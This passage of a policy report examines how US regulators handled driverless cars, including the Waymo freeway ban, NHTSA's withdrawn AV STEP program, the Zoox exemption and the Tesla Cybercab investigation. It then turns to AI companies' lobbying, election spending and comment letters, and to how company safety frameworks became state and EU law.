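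Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, although California's order applied only in that state (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's regulator had in practice changed what the company did in states with lighter rules.

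By Waymo's own analyses, its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Serious injuries also appear to be rare across the industry. According to the California State Assembly, driverless-car companies reported to NHTSA 218 crashes with injuries between 2021 and mid-2026, seven of them serious, and two deaths. But the DMV could accept Waymo's figures and still have good reason to close the freeways to it. Overall figures are little help in judging how the cars behave in a closed lane full of workers, and injury counts don't include cases where a car blocks an ambulance.

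The bar will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, so the department will again depend on the company for much of its evidence.

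## Who is shaping the federal rules for driverless cars?

California could take Waymo off its freeways because the company needs a state permit to operate there, but the federal government issues no such permit. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, and manufacturers declare that their own vehicles comply. Under this self-certification system, NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles before they reach the road, though it can check compliance afterwards. It can also investigate vehicles and issue recalls, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains.

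None of the standards covers how well software drives. If state law allows it, a company can therefore fit an ordinary car with an automated driving system (the hardware and software that do the whole driving task) and put it on the road without NHTSA's permission. Most American robotaxis and self-driving trucks fully comply with the existing standards, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles*.

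The standards mainly obstruct companies that want to leave out the steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Such a company can ask NHTSA to interpret a standard leniently, exempt its vehicles or rewrite the standard. It can also decide for itself that the standard does not apply, and wait to see whether NHTSA objects.

### Nine years without a driving standard

In November 2015, Google asked NHTSA to interpret its standards favorably for a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The agency's chief counsel replied in February 2016 that NHTSA would treat the software, not any of the passengers, as the driver. But he said this interpretation could not satisfy every standard. One requires a foot control for the brakes, which software cannot use, so Google would need an exemption or a new rule. NHTSA did not propose that new rule until June 2026.

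In September 2016 NHTSA published its first national policy on driverless cars, which asked companies to send it a safety assessment covering 15 topics. A year later, under President Trump, it cut the list to 12, dropping privacy and ethics among others. Companies could publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment", but NHTSA said it had no way to compel them to. In December 2020 the agency asked for comments on a framework for judging how well a system senses its surroundings, interprets them, plans and controls the car. No driving standard followed, and NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) says this is because the data, methods and metrics for such a standard "do not yet exist".

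The lack of a standard suited the companies, but the explanation is plausible. By law, a federal safety standard must be practicable and objective, with a test that gives a clear result. A repeatable test of whether a car behaves sensibly around a fire engine is much harder to write than a test of stopping distance.

NHTSA did impose one binding duty in June 2021, when it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. Before that, it learned of such crashes from the media, the police or companies that chose to tell it.

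NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in April 2025. Companies no longer have to report some types of crash that had seldom led to any follow-up, or send a monthly report when they have no crashes to report. They also have more time to file some reports. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) attributes the changes to the agency's own experience with the reports, and names no company that asked for them. It adds that companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before.

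The looser order still produces information that NHTSA uses. Between June and December 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, NHTSA's contacts with companies under the order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. But the reports don't include the miles each fleet drives, so nobody can work out a crash rate without figures from the companies. In a June 2026 letter about Tesla's driver-assistance feature, Full Self-Driving, Senator Ed Markey complained to NHTSA of "dangerous gaps" in its data and said Tesla had promoted the feature with misleading statistics (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

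### The rise and fall of AV STEP

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, NHTSA proposed the ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP). Companies could choose whether to join, and the program would have given the agency and the public much more information. Covington's *NHTSA Proposes New Autonomous Vehicle Program* (2025) ranks the proposal among the agency's most significant actions on autonomous vehicles up to that time.

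An applicant would send NHTSA details of how it designed, developed and operated its vehicles. An independent assessor would examine the applicant's safety case and check whether the applicant followed industry standards. NHTSA would then set terms for taking part. Requirements would differ for vehicles with and without a trained person ready to intervene. Participants would report at regular intervals and after certain events, and NHTSA would publish much of what it received.

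In return, companies that needed an exemption would get a procedure designed for driverless vehicles. Other companies would mainly get a chance to show that they had opened their work to inspection. Acceptance would not mean that NHTSA considered a vehicle safe. The agency hoped to eventually base a driving standard on data from the reports. Adam Raviv, its chief counsel at the time, argued in NHTSA's announcement that the technology needed transparency to earn the public's trust.

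The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, commented on the last day of the comment period. It warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit of joining for most potential applicants. Some of its complaints look fair. For example, NHTSA wanted counts of sudden jerks, and the Alliance pointed out that a jerk without hard braking or acceleration may mean only an uncomfortable ride. It also objected to reporting every ZIP code where a car might drive when the car could use any highway in the country.

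Other requests would have made the program much less useful. The Alliance doubted that independent assessors could do the job, and wanted companies to certify their own safety cases. It asked NHTSA to limit reports of traffic violations to those the police had ticketed, although a car with nobody inside may be hard to ticket. It also wanted to free participants from many state rules and let them charge passengers while a safety driver was still on board.

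Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes two other commenters. The ACES Mobility Coalition objected to what it saw as unnecessary reporting and new restrictions with no meaningful benefit. The National Safety Council wanted NHTSA to make the program mandatory because it thought "unproven" technology should not be on unpredictable public roads.

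NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, citing its own reevaluation, the comments and its progress on other work. Crowell & Moring report that the agency had wanted to oversee "a substantial volume of ADS operations", but the industry's response indicated "minimal" participation. Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessor and how to divide responsibility between the federal government and the states.

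Because the program was voluntary, companies could defeat it by saying they would not join, without having to show that it was a bad idea. NHTSA could have responded by making the reports compulsory, as its crash order already is, though a compulsory assessment before launch would have been hard to reconcile with self-certification. Or it could have kept the less stringent alternative from its original proposal, which the Alliance had suggested using for cars that drive themselves only in limited conditions and are likely to be privately owned.

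NHTSA had also made its own program less appealing. In April 2025, a month after comments closed, it opened an existing exemption scheme for research and demonstrations to vehicles built in the United States. In June it announced a quicker process for commercial exemptions. A company that might have joined AV STEP for an easier exemption could now seek one without the program's independent assessment or public reports.

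The Alliance did not get the program it had asked for either, a lighter one that displaced state rules. It had said it was hopeful the process could succeed. Its members did not have to do the reporting, but still had to deal with each state separately.

### Standards for cars without drivers

NHTSA spent much of 2026 proposing to remove requirements that make sense only for a human driver. In March it proposed to stop requiring gear displays, windshield wipers and defrosters in vehicles without manual controls. In April it addressed a label that must go on the driver's side, which these vehicles don't have. In June it proposed to drop the requirement that they have a brake pedal.

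The brake proposal would change the controls but not the braking a car must achieve. Required stopping distances would stay the same, but measurement would start when the software sends the electronic command instead of when a foot presses the pedal. A parking brake would still have to hold the car on a 20 percent slope for five minutes. The system that controls the brakes would have to be on board, so a company could not rely on commands sent from outside the car. One safety argument for removing the pedal is that a passenger might press it.

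Companies had asked for changes like these. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA received nearly forty comments when it asked which standards were out of date, and that some pointed to manual controls. But NHTSA had already been researching for several years how to translate the standards for vehicles without drivers. The final volume of that research, published in December 2025, covers 23 standards. The proposals were therefore not a sudden concession to recent commenters, though companies may also have influenced the research, since NHTSA consulted industry throughout.

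Transport Topics (2026) notes that the brake proposal would help Tesla introduce its Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, says the same of further equipment proposals made in October. Tesla would gain, but the changes are not specific to Tesla, because Amazon's driverless-car company, Zoox, also runs a robotaxi without a steering wheel, and any later maker of such a vehicle would benefit too.

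NHTSA does not appear to have finalized any of these proposals by early December 2026. It published 14 final rules in June, but Covington describes those as removing obsolete text from the standards.

### Zoox waits for an exemption and Tesla goes ahead

Zoox first tried to do without an exemption. It certified its robotaxi itself in July 2022, and NHTSA opened an investigation into that certification in March 2023, according to Gear Live (2026). In August 2025, Zoox became the first company to get a demonstration exemption for an American-built driverless vehicle. Zoox could carry passengers but could not charge them under NHTSA's permission letter.

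Zoox then applied for a commercial exemption. NHTSA (2026) published the application in March and took comments for 30 days. At the end of July, NHTSA (2026) exempted the vehicle from parts of eight standards until 31 July 2028, after concluding that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complied with all eight. Zoox can deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, the most the law allows. Sidley notes that this was only the second commercial exemption for an autonomous vehicle and the first for one that carries passengers. Nuro received the earlier exemption in 2020 for a small delivery vehicle.

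NHTSA used to set a single list of operating terms for the life of a vehicle, but it can adjust Zoox's terms as the technology changes, including at the company's request. The agency can tighten the terms quickly after a problem, but it can also loosen them quickly, and its description of the process mentions no public comment on later changes. So the most important decisions about where and how Zoox operates may come after the docket has closed.

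Writing for Reason, a libertarian magazine, Tosin Akintola argued that Zoox now has "all the advantages of incumbency, which could enable regulatory capture". Zoox's head start may not last, because NHTSA is revising all eight standards from which it exempted Zoox, and competitors may not need exemptions once it finishes. Zoox also had support from outside the industry, including cyclists, disability groups and road safety organisations, though transport unions opposed its application. The US Chamber of Commerce backed the application as a way of keeping up with China (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*).

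On the day it announced the exemption, NHTSA announced an interim final rule that lets it exempt vehicles built before an exemption takes effect. An interim final rule can take effect before the agency considers comments. The old wording had seemed to cover only vehicles built afterwards, which would have been a problem for a company that already had a fleet. The change helps early deployers in particular, because a company can now start production at its own risk and apply for an exemption later.

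Tesla self-certified the Cybercab and launched it in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (Condon, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation the next day. The agency wanted Tesla's technical data and wanted to know whether the company had concluded that some standards do not apply to a car without human controls. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Tesla and the administration both want to remove regulatory barriers but may disagree about how fast Tesla can move.

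Sharing the administration's goals did not protect Tesla from the investigation. But NHTSA was already working on rules that would make a car like the Cybercab legal. If those rules become final before the investigation ends, Tesla may face little more than questions about its early vehicles, which it will have been operating for months.

### Who will write the first driving standard?

In March 2026 NHTSA began work on a rule for how well automated driving systems must perform. It plans to identify the driving skills that need testing and ask the public how to assess them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes the work as a response to road mishaps. On 8 July NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews. Members of Congress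 then introduced a bill that would require emergency hotlines and enforceable performance standards, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

NHTSA turned to an industry body for help with the standard. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million consortium called A2SCEND, in partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the engineering society SAE International. A2SCEND's experts will gather data and make recommendations, and NHTSA told Reason that it would provide the funding. The agency announced the consortium on the last day of an SAE conference, where Morrison called SAE "an incredible safety partner" (Morrison, in *SAE ATS Keynote*).

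NHTSA did not say who the members would be or how they would vote. Safety groups and independent engineers would have much more influence if they could block a recommendation than if they could only attend. Public money should make A2SCEND less dependent on companies than a body funded by their fees, but the companies will still have most of the driving data.

SAE's affiliate has run a consortium of this kind before. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium began in 2019, and a Ford executive told METRO Magazine that it aimed to speed up "standards that can lead to rule making". Its members are companies. In November 2023, according to Torc, they were Aurora, General Motors and Cruise, Lyft, Motional, Uber, Volkswagen, Waymo, and two new members, Torc and Zoox. Waymo, the largest early deployer, joined only in January 2023, according to the consortium's news releases, so it did not set the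 consortium's direction at the start.

Members of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium agree on best practices, which the consortium hopes will become formal standards. Its *Who We Are* speaks of "setting the bar for other industry participants" and of giving the industry a unified voice. It also quotes a remark that the group is small enough to reach agreement faster than many standards committees do. The group is probably faster partly because no member represents pedestrians or fire departments.

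This work is already part of binding law in California's 2026 rules. California chose the practices after a long public process, so their adoption doesn't mean they are weak. NHTSA would also have to propose any standard and take comments before adopting it. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, still insisted that A2SCEND should not replace binding federal requirements.

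NHTSA could also model its rules on a global technical regulation on automated driving. The United States voted for the regulation on 24 June 2026, along with China, Japan and Europe, two days before NHTSA withdrew AV STEP. It requires a safety case, a system for managing safety within the company, and monitoring after launch. It does not bind companies in the United States unless NHTSA writes the requirements into a standard. That may be difficult, because American standards need objective tests and whether a safety case is convincing is a matter of judgment. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had urged NHTSA to build on the global regulation, so at least part of the industry was willing to accept international rules that included a safety case.

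### What a federal standard would do to state rules

A federal standard could also displace state rules. Under the existing vehicle safety law, a state cannot keep a standard that differs from a federal one on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. There has been no federal driving standard, so states have had a lot of room to set their own rules. NHTSA says A2SCEND's work will inform "a single national standard" that ends the patchwork of state regulation. If that standard were weak, states might be unable to make up for it, although they would still license operators and enforce traffic laws.

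Companies have also asked Congress for preemption, without success so far. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the design and performance of automated driving systems. It would also have raised the limit on exempt vehicles in stages, from 2,500 a year for each manufacturer to 100,000. The Senate never passed its own version. House members revived the idea under the same name in early 2026, with a limit of 90,000, but the 2,500 limit was still in force when NHTSA exempted Zoox that July.

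Truck companies want national rules even more, because their vehicles routinely cross state lines. In September 2026 the Department of Transportation published a strategy that includes rules for driverless trucks and freight corridors between states (Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking*). A small dispute over warning devices shows how much these companies depend on federal officials. When a truck breaks down, its driver must place devices such as reflective triangles on the road. Waymo and Aurora asked the federal trucking agency to let driverless trucks use flashing lights on the cab instead. The agency refused in December 2024, then gave Aurora a temporary waiver in October 2025.

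### What companies asked for and what they got

| Company request or action | Federal response | Date of response |
|---|---|---|
| Google asks NHTSA to treat its software as the driver | Agreed, but a foot brake would still need an exemption or new rule | February 2016 |
| Nuro seeks an exemption for a delivery vehicle | Granted | February 2020 |
| Waymo and Aurora want cab lights instead of warning triangles | Refused, then a temporary waiver for Aurora | December 2024 and October 2025 |
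| Zoox seeks to demonstrate its robotaxi | Allowed, but with no paid rides | August 2025 |
| The Alliance wants a lighter AV STEP that displaces state rules | Program withdrawn, state rules untouched | June 2026 |
| Commenters want manual-control requirements changed | Proposed for several standards | From March 2026 |
| Zoox seeks a commercial exemption | Granted for two years, with conditions | July 2026 |
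| Robomart seeks an exemption for a low-speed vehicle | Under review when NHTSA announced the Zoox exemption | July 2026 |
| Tesla certifies the Cybercab itself | Investigation opened | September 2026 |

Federal policy clearly changed, but less of the binding text changed than you would expect from the announcements. NHTSA loosened the crash-reporting order, abandoned AV STEP and changed the exemption process. Most of its changes to the standards themselves are still proposals, and the driving standard has no text to compare.

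Most federal action went the way companies wanted, but it did not always benefit the same companies. The exemption helped Zoox. The brake proposal would help Zoox and Tesla but do little for companies whose cars already have pedals. Ending AV STEP spared everyone some paperwork, but it also took away a way for careful companies to distinguish themselves from careless ones. The industry's broadest request, a single set of national rules, remains unmet.

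It is much harder to show that the companies caused the movement, because the presidency changed hands five days after NHTSA proposed AV STEP, and the new administration had its own reasons for deregulating. When Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced the new policy in April 2025, he said the country was "in a race with China" and promised to "slash red tape", according to Transportation Today's *NHTSA unveils automated vehicle framework*. The first Trump administration had also trimmed the previous government's policy on driverless cars, in 2017.

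Officials refused the companies' request about warning triangles under Biden and granted a version of it under Trump. The request stayed much the same, which suggests that the administration mattered more than the quality of the companies' arguments. But this is only one case, and Aurora had gained experience with driverless trucks in the meantime.

A change of administration does not rule out company influence either, because companies can help elect a president or persuade new officials before they announce a policy. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in 2024. The spending apparently did not get Tesla everything it wanted, since NHTSA opened an investigation the day after the Cybercab's launch. But it may have gotten Tesla officials' attention, which would not appear in a docket.

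NHTSA's leaders also met the companies often. In March 2026 Morrison held a public discussion with the chief executives of Aurora, Waymo and Zoox, the same day NHTSA announced its work on a driving standard. The afternoon workshop asked participants about safety, barriers to innovation and commercial deployment. The meeting was at least public, and a docket was open for written comments. Morrison had limited power to give the executives what they wanted. He told NHTSA's *National AV Safety Forum* that administrators have no "magic wand" and must work within the vehicle safety law.

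The withdrawal of AV STEP is the best evidence that the industry's comments mattered, because NHTSA cited the low participation that companies had predicted. But if the administration had wanted to keep the program, it could have changed it or made parts of it compulsory, and it preferred other methods. The comments probably made the withdrawal easier to justify without being decisive.

The public lost something in some of these decisions but not in others. A car without a brake pedal is no more dangerous if it stops in the same distance, and it may be safer. The end of AV STEP deprived the public of independent assessments and published reports, but perhaps not many. The companies most willing to volunteer would probably have been those with good records, and Waymo already publishes analyses of its crashes. A mandatory program would have revealed more about other companies, but NHTSA never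 proposed one.

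## What do AI companies tell rule-makers, and through which channels?

When companies write to federal agencies about AI, they cite fewer sources than universities, civil society groups or trade associations do. Experts on AI policy point to these letters less often than to private meetings and to companies' influence over which questions officials discuss. Companies are also spending more on lobbying and elections. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of this changed a final rule, partly because many federal dockets on AI have never led to one.

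### Comment letters

Tran and colleagues collected the comments on 40 AI dockets at 10 federal agencies. Some dockets concerned proposed rules, while in others the agency only asked the public for information. The researchers kept a docket only if the agency later published a response, such as guidance or a report. They also dropped very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, leaving 2,664 of 13,698 comments. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, and adjusted for length because longer comments cite more.

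A company comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. The table shows how many sources other commenters cited for every one that companies cited in comments of equal length. An asterisk marks a difference that chance could explain.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
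| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The researchers identified companies by industry code, so the figures include businesses that merely use AI. Readers can learn little from these figures about OpenAI or Google in particular.

Companies mostly cited websites and rarely cited legal sources. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate and government documents at more than twice the companies' rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies rely on informal sources and leave the legal case to their trade associations. That would make sense, since legal citations seemed to help commenters in Carpenter and colleagues' study of financial rules. But Tran and colleagues compared averages and did not match companies with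 the associations they belong to, so the two groups of letters may come from different industries.

Companies did not cite their own work more than other commenters did, although the researchers had expected them to because an earlier study of public health consultations had found that pattern. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them made 55 percent of all the self-citations. Those 38 were made up of 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. Tran and colleagues conclude that the risk lies with a few organisations that keep supplying their own evidence, not with industry as a whole.

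But the study's method may undercount how often companies cite themselves. It detects self-citations from the author's affiliation, which is recorded more completely for research articles than for websites, and companies mostly cite websites. A company that linked to its own blog ten times might not be counted as citing itself at all. When companies did cite their own research, 64 percent of the citations were to preprints, papers that had not been through peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. The company figure is based on only 117 citations.

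According to the theory of information capture, companies can gain control over a regulator's decisions by sending it more technical material than others can match. If companies did this through comments, their letters should contain more evidence than other people's, but they contain less. Tran and colleagues therefore doubt that companies capture agencies this way through comments alone.

That is a reasonable conclusion about citations, but a citation usually points to something that others can look up. A letter full of a developer's unpublished test results needs no citations, so in this study it would look like a letter with little evidence. The study also measures only what commenters supplied, not what they asked for or whether an agency changed anything in response.

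### Meetings and the agenda

Agencies publish most of the comments they receive, which makes comments easier to study than private meetings. To learn about less visible channels, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, research organisations and civil society. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of possible channels and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

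| Channel | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics and think tanks | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technology executives and experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |

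Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Interviewees said AI companies did this by arguing that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, running workshops that drew attention to some risks and away from others, and offering their own voluntary policies as a starting point for regulation. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details because officials cannot produce comparable figures.

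The same staffer thought that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law. They would avoid new compliance costs, while their competitors would have to meet the same standard. This is the clearest description in the interviews of how an early deployer could gain from a rule. But only three interviews touched on companies using rules against competitors, and an economist dismissed the idea that regulation would be what kept rivals out of an industry with "billion-dollar training runs". Most interviewees worried more about weak rules or none at all, and most did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy.

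One expert called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence" because governments often defer to it. A trade association can create an impression of consensus even when a few large members control its decisions.

The interviews, like the study of comment letters, give little evidence that companies overload officials with information. Only one expert thought they did. Nine interviews raised nearly the opposite concern, that companies hold back information or release only what helps them. This would fit with the shortage of sources in company letters, but that shortage could also arise because people who work at universities are more used to writing with footnotes.

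The counts show how many interviews raised a channel, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample was small and not random, and the list of channels may have prompted some answers. The interviews are mainly a record of what informed outsiders thought in early 2024. At least one answer is probably out of date. Only four interviews named donations as an important channel, but AI companies and their investors have since put far more money into elections.

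### Arguments in the news

Companies also make some of their case in public. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from bribery to exaggerating what AI can do. They found 249 instances in 89 of the articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The most common argument, which appeared in 16 percent of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

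The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection they had built by sharing stories about AI regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories.

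Neither percentage measures how much lobbying took place. Reporters at a summit hear what executives say on stage, but they do not attend a lobbyist's meeting with an official a month later. A comment letter on an obscure docket may never make the news. A study based on coverage of large events will therefore tend to find plenty of public argument and little lobbying, regardless of how companies divide their time between the two.

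The search terms probably also affected the results. The researchers kept only Reuters stories with certain words in the headline, including company names, "antitrust" and "rule", so it is not surprising that many of the stories were about companies accused of breaking the law.

Two people coded each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They settled disagreements by discussion, but another team might have settled them differently.

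Birhane and colleagues call these activities mechanisms of capture without testing whether they harmed the public or changed a rule. For example, "playing victim" covers public complaints about unfair rules, even when the complaints are correct. They acknowledge that their results do not show any effect on regulation, but still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their list is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for measuring capture.

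### Spending on lobbying

Official filings are a firmer measure of effort because companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 61 percent more than in the same months of 2025. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

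Older technology companies such as Google and Microsoft still spend more on lobbying than the AI start-ups, although the gap is narrowing. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in previous years, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. By the second quarter, Anthropic alone was spending more than Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

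Company lobbying totals leave out what trade associations spend on their members' behalf. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted both and put first-quarter spending by 11 technology companies and their associations at $20 million. But the totals also cover every subject a company lobbies on, including many unrelated to AI safety.

Companies may be spending more because they have more legislation to fight, so rising spending does not necessarily mean rising influence. POGO notes that members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, about half of them aimed at reducing harms.

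### Spending on elections

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI developers and a few prominent individuals at more than $180 million, including gifts to groups that do not disclose their donors. The center campaigns for tighter limits on this kind of spending.

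The donors disagreed about policy. Sledge (2026) analysed federal election filings for *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found two rival networks. OpenAI's president and investors in the company funded the larger one, Leading the Future. The other, Public First, says it supports tighter regulation than its rival does, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. One AI safety campaigner told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Public First's spending contradicts this.

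The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one New York candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the state legislature, lost. The networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left, according to The Intercept's figures as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

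Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, and so did the groups' biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By the morning after the election, the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). It won every race in safe seats, but its candidates there were going to win anyway (White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Those victories are therefore not evidence of the super PACs' influence, just as a granted request is not evidence of a company's influence if the agency would have granted it without the company's letter.

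The money may have affected policy despite the losses. A legislator who saw $21.3 million spent on one primary may hesitate to sponsor an AI bill, while another may conclude from November's results that voters will reward sponsoring one. Either reaction could affect future laws without appearing in a spending report.

### The missing study

None of this evidence links what an AI company asked for to what a final rule says. A researcher would have to trace the companies' requests into the binding text, much as Du and colleagues did for financial rules. A first attempt could start with the letters Tran and colleagues gathered for 40 AI dockets, each of which has some published response from the agency. But where that response is guidance or a report, it does not bind companies, and getting a sentence into it is a much smaller achievement than changing a rule.

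The researcher would also need to know what companies said in private. Wei and colleagues note that many industry players who publicly support AI regulation are often much less supportive in private. A researcher who took the letters at face value could credit a company with winning a rule it had quietly tried to stop.

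## How much of AI safety law began as company practice?

The central duty in American AI safety law is to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is a developer's policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Companies had been writing these frameworks for two years before California made them compulsory. California, New York and the European Union then added duties that companies had not generally taken on, above all reporting dangerous incidents to the government. But the American laws left out the most demanding promise companies had made, to hold back a model if they could not make it safe enough.

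### What companies promised before the laws

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, to publish reports on what their models could do, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each level required. OpenAI published a framework in December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. According to AI News, Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging the others and contributing to later laws.

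At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

Not all of this was the companies' own idea. They could see that regulation might be coming. The White House had sought the 2023 commitments, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had helped devise the scaling policy. A clause that moved from a company document into a statute may therefore have started with a government or a nonprofit.

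### Nine duties compared

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws mainly bind companies that train the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier developers") and earn more than $500 million a year. The EU entries in the table come from the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act.

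| Duty | Earlier company practice | Legal text | What the law did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Anthropic and OpenAI, from 2023 | US states: publish it and follow it. EU: give it to the AI Office and publish a summary if needed | Copied and made enforceable |
| Set thresholds for severe risk | In most frameworks | US states: explain the company's own thresholds. EU: set measurable tiers, covering four named risks | Copied in the US, tightened in the EU |
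| Report on a new model's risks | "System cards" at release | US states: publish a report by release. EU: also send the AI Office a detailed one | Copied in the US, tightened in the EU |
| Protect model weights | White House commitment, 2023 | US states: describe the precautions. EU: meet a stated security goal | Copied in the US, tightened in the EU |
| Use outside testers | White House commitment, 2023 | US states: disclose how far outsiders were involved. EU: use them, with exceptions | Weakened in the US, tightened in the EU |
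| Hold back a model that is too risky | Promised in Seoul, 2024 | US states: no such duty. EU: go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Left out in the US, copied in the EU |
| Report dangerous incidents to the government | No general practice | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours. EU: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Added |
| Report risks from internal use | Patchy | California: summaries to the state's emergency office, normally every three months | Added |
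| Protect staff who report dangers | Anthropic let staff report breaches of its policy anonymously | California: no retaliation against safety staff, and an anonymous channel | Tightened |

The American states mostly took a company practice and required every large developer to adopt it. This matters most for developers that had done less, and it means a company can no longer drop its framework when a rival is catching up. The EU went further and set standards for what the framework must contain, though each company still proposes its own test of acceptable risk.

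### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature approved SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

| Issue | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No rule |
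| Ability to shut a model down completely | Required | No rule |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
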